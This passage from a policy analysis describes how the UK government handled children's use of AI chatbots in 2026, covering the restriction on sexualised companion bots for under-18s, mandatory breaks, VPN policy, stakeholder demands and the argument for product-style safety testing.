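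Ministers and officials described the first rule in several ways, and the differences will matter when lawyers draft the regulations. The progress statement refers in one place to services that "primarily offer sexualised content" and in another to those whose "primary purpose" is to provide sexual relationships. The government's press release, *Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move*, referred to "romantic companion" chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, spoke of sexual *or romantic* role-play, according to the law firm CMS's note *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026).

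A hypothetical app might offer teenagers a chatbot boyfriend that remembers everything they tell it, says it loves them and never writes anything explicit. The company would probably have to turn away a 15-year-old under Kendall's description, but probably not under the progress statement, because the relationship is not sexual. Yet 5Rights and the Molly Rose Foundation had this sort of product in mind when they explained how a child could become dependent.

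The wording on general chatbots varies too. In her foreword to the progress statement, Kendall promised to restrict features "specifically designed" to enable sexually explicit interaction. A teenager may be able to talk a general chatbot into sexual role-play even if it has no such feature, because its maker failed to prevent the behaviour. Elsewhere in the statement, the department covered any feature that enables sexual role-play, whether or not it was designed to. The broader wording fits the evidence better, since the department cited research that found grooming-like behaviour on general-purpose services as well as on romantic companions.

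The department chose not to set a minimum age for general chatbots, even though large majorities in every group it surveyed wanted one. It reported that 66% of "children" were in favour, but that figure was for volunteers aged 16 to 21.

### The July decisions

A month later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that chatbots would have to introduce regular breaks for all users under 18, because it was worried about children spending too long with chatbots and becoming attached to them. Experts, including an advisory panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner, would help decide how often the breaks happen and how long they last. If the breaks have a set length, they are presumably real pauses, which would go further than the break reminders OpenAI had suggested in May.

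A pause limits how long a child talks to a chatbot at one time, but it does not change how the chatbot behaves when the child returns. The chatbot could still combine memory, flattery and simulated empathy, which 5Rights had argued do most harm together.

In the same document, the department said social media companies must, by default, switch off autoplay and personalised feeds for 16- and 17-year-olds and close their services to them between midnight and 6am. It proposed no equivalent limit on a chatbot's memory, which also personalises what a teenager sees. 16- and 17-year-olds will be able to change the social media settings, including the overnight closure, but the chatbot breaks are mandatory, even when a teenager is using the chatbot for schoolwork.

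The department said in June that it would not age-gate general chatbots, but to give breaks only to under-18s, a company has to know or guess which users are under 18. It could estimate their ages from their behaviour, as OpenAI already does, or give everyone breaks unless they prove they are adults. The second option would protect more children but give adults a reason to hand over identification for ordinary use, which is what civil-liberties groups feared. The department has not said which option it expects.

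The government was much less definite about mental health. It said it would work with regulators on chatbots that give children harmful advice and would consider "all options", including banning children from certain services if other safeguards were not enough. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, can already act against chatbots within its remit, including those that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A general chatbot that makes no such claim may fall outside that remit, even if teenagers regularly confide in it. The MHRA was reviewing the rules for AI in healthcare and planned to respond to recommendations later in the year.

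The department exempted chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings" from the measures and left the definitions to the regulations. The exemption seems sensible for a bank's help assistant, which few children would treat as a friend. It is harder to apply to an assistant that a company sells to both offices and families. It does not mention educational chatbots, so an AI tutor inside a school platform, an example techUK gave, may still have to include breaks. It is also unclear whether the exemption will cover the separate duties on illegal content, which the government promised in February to impose on all providers.

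The government decided not to ban or age-gate VPNs, but asked Ofcom to research how services could detect VPN traffic and stop children using it to get round safeguards. This is close to what the Age Verification Providers Association had recommended instead of a ban. The government also called on VPN companies to make their products less accessible to children without parental consent, and said it would take further action if evasion became a significant problem.

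### How the main demands fared

The table compares what the groups had asked for with the government's position after July.

| Who asked | Demand | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Commissioner | Keep under-18s off every chatbot until its maker proves it safe | Refused | Children can still use general chatbots |
| 5Rights | A minimum age of 13 for chatbots | Refused | No general age limit |
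| 5Rights, IWF | Compulsory testing or certification | Undecided | Government will return to safety by design |
| Samaritans | No companion chatbots for minors | Partly met | The rule covers mainly sexual ones |
| Samaritans, IWF | Illegal content duties for all chatbots | Undecided | Promised, but the details depend on regulations |
| Molly Rose Foundation | Limits on flattery and prompts to keep talking | Partly met | Breaks, but no limits on the features themselves |
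| Molly Rose Foundation | A new Online Safety Act | Undecided | Government says it will build on the existing one |
| IWF | Software that blocks nude images on children's devices | Partly met | Companies had three months to act before the government would legislate |
| OpenAI | Keep general chatbots open to young people | Met | Adults only for sexually explicit features |
| techUK | Confine new duties to companion services | Partly met | Business chatbots exempt, general ones covered |
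| techUK | One age check that works across several services | Partly met | Government is exploring reusable checks |
| techUK, Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group | No age limit on VPNs | Met for now | Government will keep VPNs under review |
| Open Rights Group | No age limits on chatbots | Partly met | No age gate for general use; effect of breaks unclear |
| Open Rights Group | Compulsory standards for age-check companies | Partly met | Government will support standards but has not made them compulsory |
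| Conservatives | A minimum age of 16 for social media | Met | Due to take effect in 2027 |
| Liberal Democrats | A firm timeline | Partly met | Firmer for social media than for chatbots |

The outcomes do not show which groups had the most influence. For example, OpenAI wanted young people to keep their access to chatbots, and so did many of the parents, charities and children who told the government that chatbots were useful for learning.

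The government explained some of its reasoning, writing that its policy on VPNs "reflects that evidence", meaning polling and responses to the consultation. In the full questionnaire, 38% of respondents ranked more education for children first among ways to prevent evasion and 34% ranked restrictions on VPNs first, a small difference among people who chose to respond. Polling by Childnet, an online safety charity, had found that children who used VPNs did so most often to protect their privacy. The government also quoted objections from Kape Technologies, a VPN company, and from techUK and the NSPCC. The NSPCC argued that a ban would take away children's privacy protections "without making children meaningfully safer". This put a children's charity on the same side as the industry and the civil-liberties groups, which makes it harder to present the decision as a victory for any one camp.

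On breaks, the government cited "strong concern" among respondents about prolonged use and attachment, without crediting a particular organisation. On sexual chatbots, it said it shared the concerns people had raised. The progress statement quoted the IWF's warning about conversations that resemble grooming. It also quoted an account, supplied by the NSPCC, from a 13-year-old girl who told Childline that sexual role-play with a chatbot "feels more real" than explicit material online. According to a footnote, such accounts come from real Childline users but are not necessarily in their exact words.

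### Replies from MPs, lawyers and researchers

Kendall presented the decisions to the House of Commons on 15 June. According to Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s*, she said no other country had yet barred under-18s from sexualised chatbots. She said the Children's Commissioner and two Labour MPs, Laura Kyrke-Smith and Emily Darlington, had raised the issue.

Despite that acknowledgement, the policy was far from the Commissioner's own, since the government left most chatbots open to children and restricted one kind of content.

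Kendall also told MPs that there were serious concerns about therapy apps, but that some might have benefits. She promised a further statement in July on these apps and on wider chatbot measures. The breaks were a new commitment in the July statement, but the department was still considering its options on therapy apps.

In an exchange reproduced in Lewis (2026), in *DSIT*, the Conservative MP Sir Julian Lewis called the announcement Kendall's "finest hour" and complained mildly that the prime minister had upstaged her. He asked about Australia, where he had seen reports that as many as 61% of young people were getting round the social media restrictions. He admitted that the figure came from AI, so it is poor evidence of the true share. Kendall began her answer by conceding that "kids are savvy".

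Lewis was speaking about social media, as Conservatives mostly had in February. His praise suggests that a ban for under-16s appealed to the opposition, whose leading figures had demanded one, but it does not show what he or his party thought of the chatbot rules. His worry about evasion also applies to those rules, because a teenager who borrows an adult's account could reach sexual features locked for under-18s.

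Lawyers at CMS raised doubts within days, in a note published on 25 June under a heading that referred to "the limits of an outright ban". One obvious limit is that a ban based on a service's primary purpose gives a company a reason to change how it describes that purpose. A sexual companion app could add a diary, a language course and a recipe finder, then call itself a general assistant. It would still have to lock its sexual features for under-18s, but it could keep letting them use everything else. Regulations based on how people use a service, or how it makes money, would be harder to avoid.

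Oxford researchers made a different criticism, saying that young people had bigger worries about AI than sexual content. The government's own figures partly support this. Among the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded to the children's consultation, 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% wanted restrictions on those that encourage longer conversations. These volunteers were not typical of their age group, and the figures do not show whether they worried even more about sexual content. But the results suggest that a policy centred on sexual content would leave many young people's concerns unaddressed.

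The government accepted part of this in July when it described emotional dependence as a "novel harm". Its plans for measuring the results are still much better developed for social media than for chatbots. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, will pay for nationwide studies that follow tens of thousands of teenagers to find out how the social media ban affects young people's mental health. For chatbots, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology mentioned surveys of attitudes, which could show whether parents like the breaks but not whether the breaks make a child less attached to a chatbot.

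### What the decisions meant for charities and privacy groups

The NSPCC, SWGfL and the Molly Rose Foundation had argued against a blanket social media ban and preferred other measures, but the government made a ban the main policy in its June announcement. It also adopted some of what the charities wanted. On 8 June, Starmer had told companies to put technology on children's phones to detect and block nude images, and said the government would legislate if they took no meaningful steps within three months. The NSPCC had asked for this kind of protection in February, and the IWF gave it higher priority than any rule on chatbots.

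Reported enforcement had also increased. In March, Kidron had complained of a single £55,000 fine. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that by June Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines. The government promised Ofcom enough money to enforce the new restrictions and asked it to report on its progress. These steps answer some of the charities' complaints about speed, though £4 million is a small sum for the largest technology companies and the total does not show whether services became safer.

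The decisions were better for privacy groups than the February plan had suggested. A woman who wants to ask a general chatbot about domestic abuse should not have to pass an age check, unless the company mistakes her question for a request for sexual content or asks for proof of age to avoid the breaks. The government also said it would explore checks that confirm a person is old enough without requiring full identification every time, and asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy.

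In the June statement, the department accepted that more adults would have to prove their age. It added that nearly three quarters of adults who responded to the consultation were willing to do so more often if this kept children safer. These respondents were volunteers, and the figure combines parents with non-parents, whose answers differed widely.

### The argument for treating chatbots as products

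In a July statement to Andy Burnham, the Online Safety Act Network, a group of campaigners and experts on the Act, objected that the government was regulating chatbots by their content rather than as products. The NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and 5Rights supported the same objection in the joint statement published by Check My Ads.

A regulator enforcing content rules would check the app with the devoted boyfriend for illegal or sexually explicit messages and find none. Under product rules, the company would have to examine the whole design before releasing it. It might ask what happens when a lonely 14-year-old uses the app every evening for two months, and whether the app's memory and declarations of love make the child withdraw from other people. If the risk were serious, the company would have to change the design or keep children out, even though no single message broke a rule.

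The criticism does not apply to the government's mandatory breaks, which regulate how a chatbot works regardless of what it says. But the breaks add one safety feature to every product without requiring anyone to check whether a particular product is dangerous. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had acknowledged the larger demand in June, when it listed safety by design and "risk-based duties on AI chatbots" among proposals that needed further attention and said it would come back to them.

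In November a group of MPs and peers called for companies to test chatbots for safety, as makers of other products do. The proposal resembled the risk assessments in Kidron's amendments and the certification 5Rights wanted.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the gaps in Britain's rules for the most capable AI models. The gaps concerned safety evidence before release, independent verification of companies' claims, and liability and redress for people who suffer harm. These models power the best-known general chatbots, so new rules on them could also make those chatbots safer, but might do little about a small companion app that runs on an older or cheaper model.

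The advantage of testing chatbots like goods is that a company must show its product is safe before a child is at risk. But a company can change a chatbot overnight, unlike a toy it has already sold, and the new version may behave differently. Testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers could take hours, but testing whether users become dependent on it might take months, and the company could replace the version being tested before then. No standard test for dependence exists yet. A workable system would probably have to combine quick tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and let the regulator withdraw approval.

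The MPs and peers asked for more than OpenAI had accepted in its May blueprint, because a company can promise to reduce a risk without letting anyone else check the result.

### The regulations in December

The government had made the most progress on social media. On 7 December it announced that, from 26 May 2027, most platforms would have to stop under-16s from holding accounts (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). The government expects these platforms to include YouTube, X and Facebook, and they will have to use highly effective age checks.

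By then a different department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), was presenting the policy. It published the announcement, *Childhood first* (2026), in the names of Burnham and Lisa Nandy. By the autumn it had also become the lead publisher of the government's guide to the new rules, *Fact sheet* (2026). Kendall and the science department had made the promises on chatbots, so campaigners may now have to persuade different ministers to keep them.

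The chatbot rules are on a slower timetable. In June the government said it would put further regulations before Parliament within 12 months of its progress statement. In July it promised further regulations within a year of the new document, which would give it until mid-July 2027. The regulations would probably use section 214A, the power over children's access to internet services, because sexual role-play and long conversations are not in themselves illegal. Both Houses would then have to approve the rules, and companies would need time to prepare.

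Section 216A deals separately with illegal content. The government said in July that it would "act swiftly" to bring the remaining chatbots within the rules. Its progress report to Parliament is due by 31 December, unless it lays draft regulations first.

The June and July decisions on chatbots will have no legal force until Parliament approves regulations to implement them. Until then, companion apps outside the Online Safety Act have no new duty to build in breaks for children.
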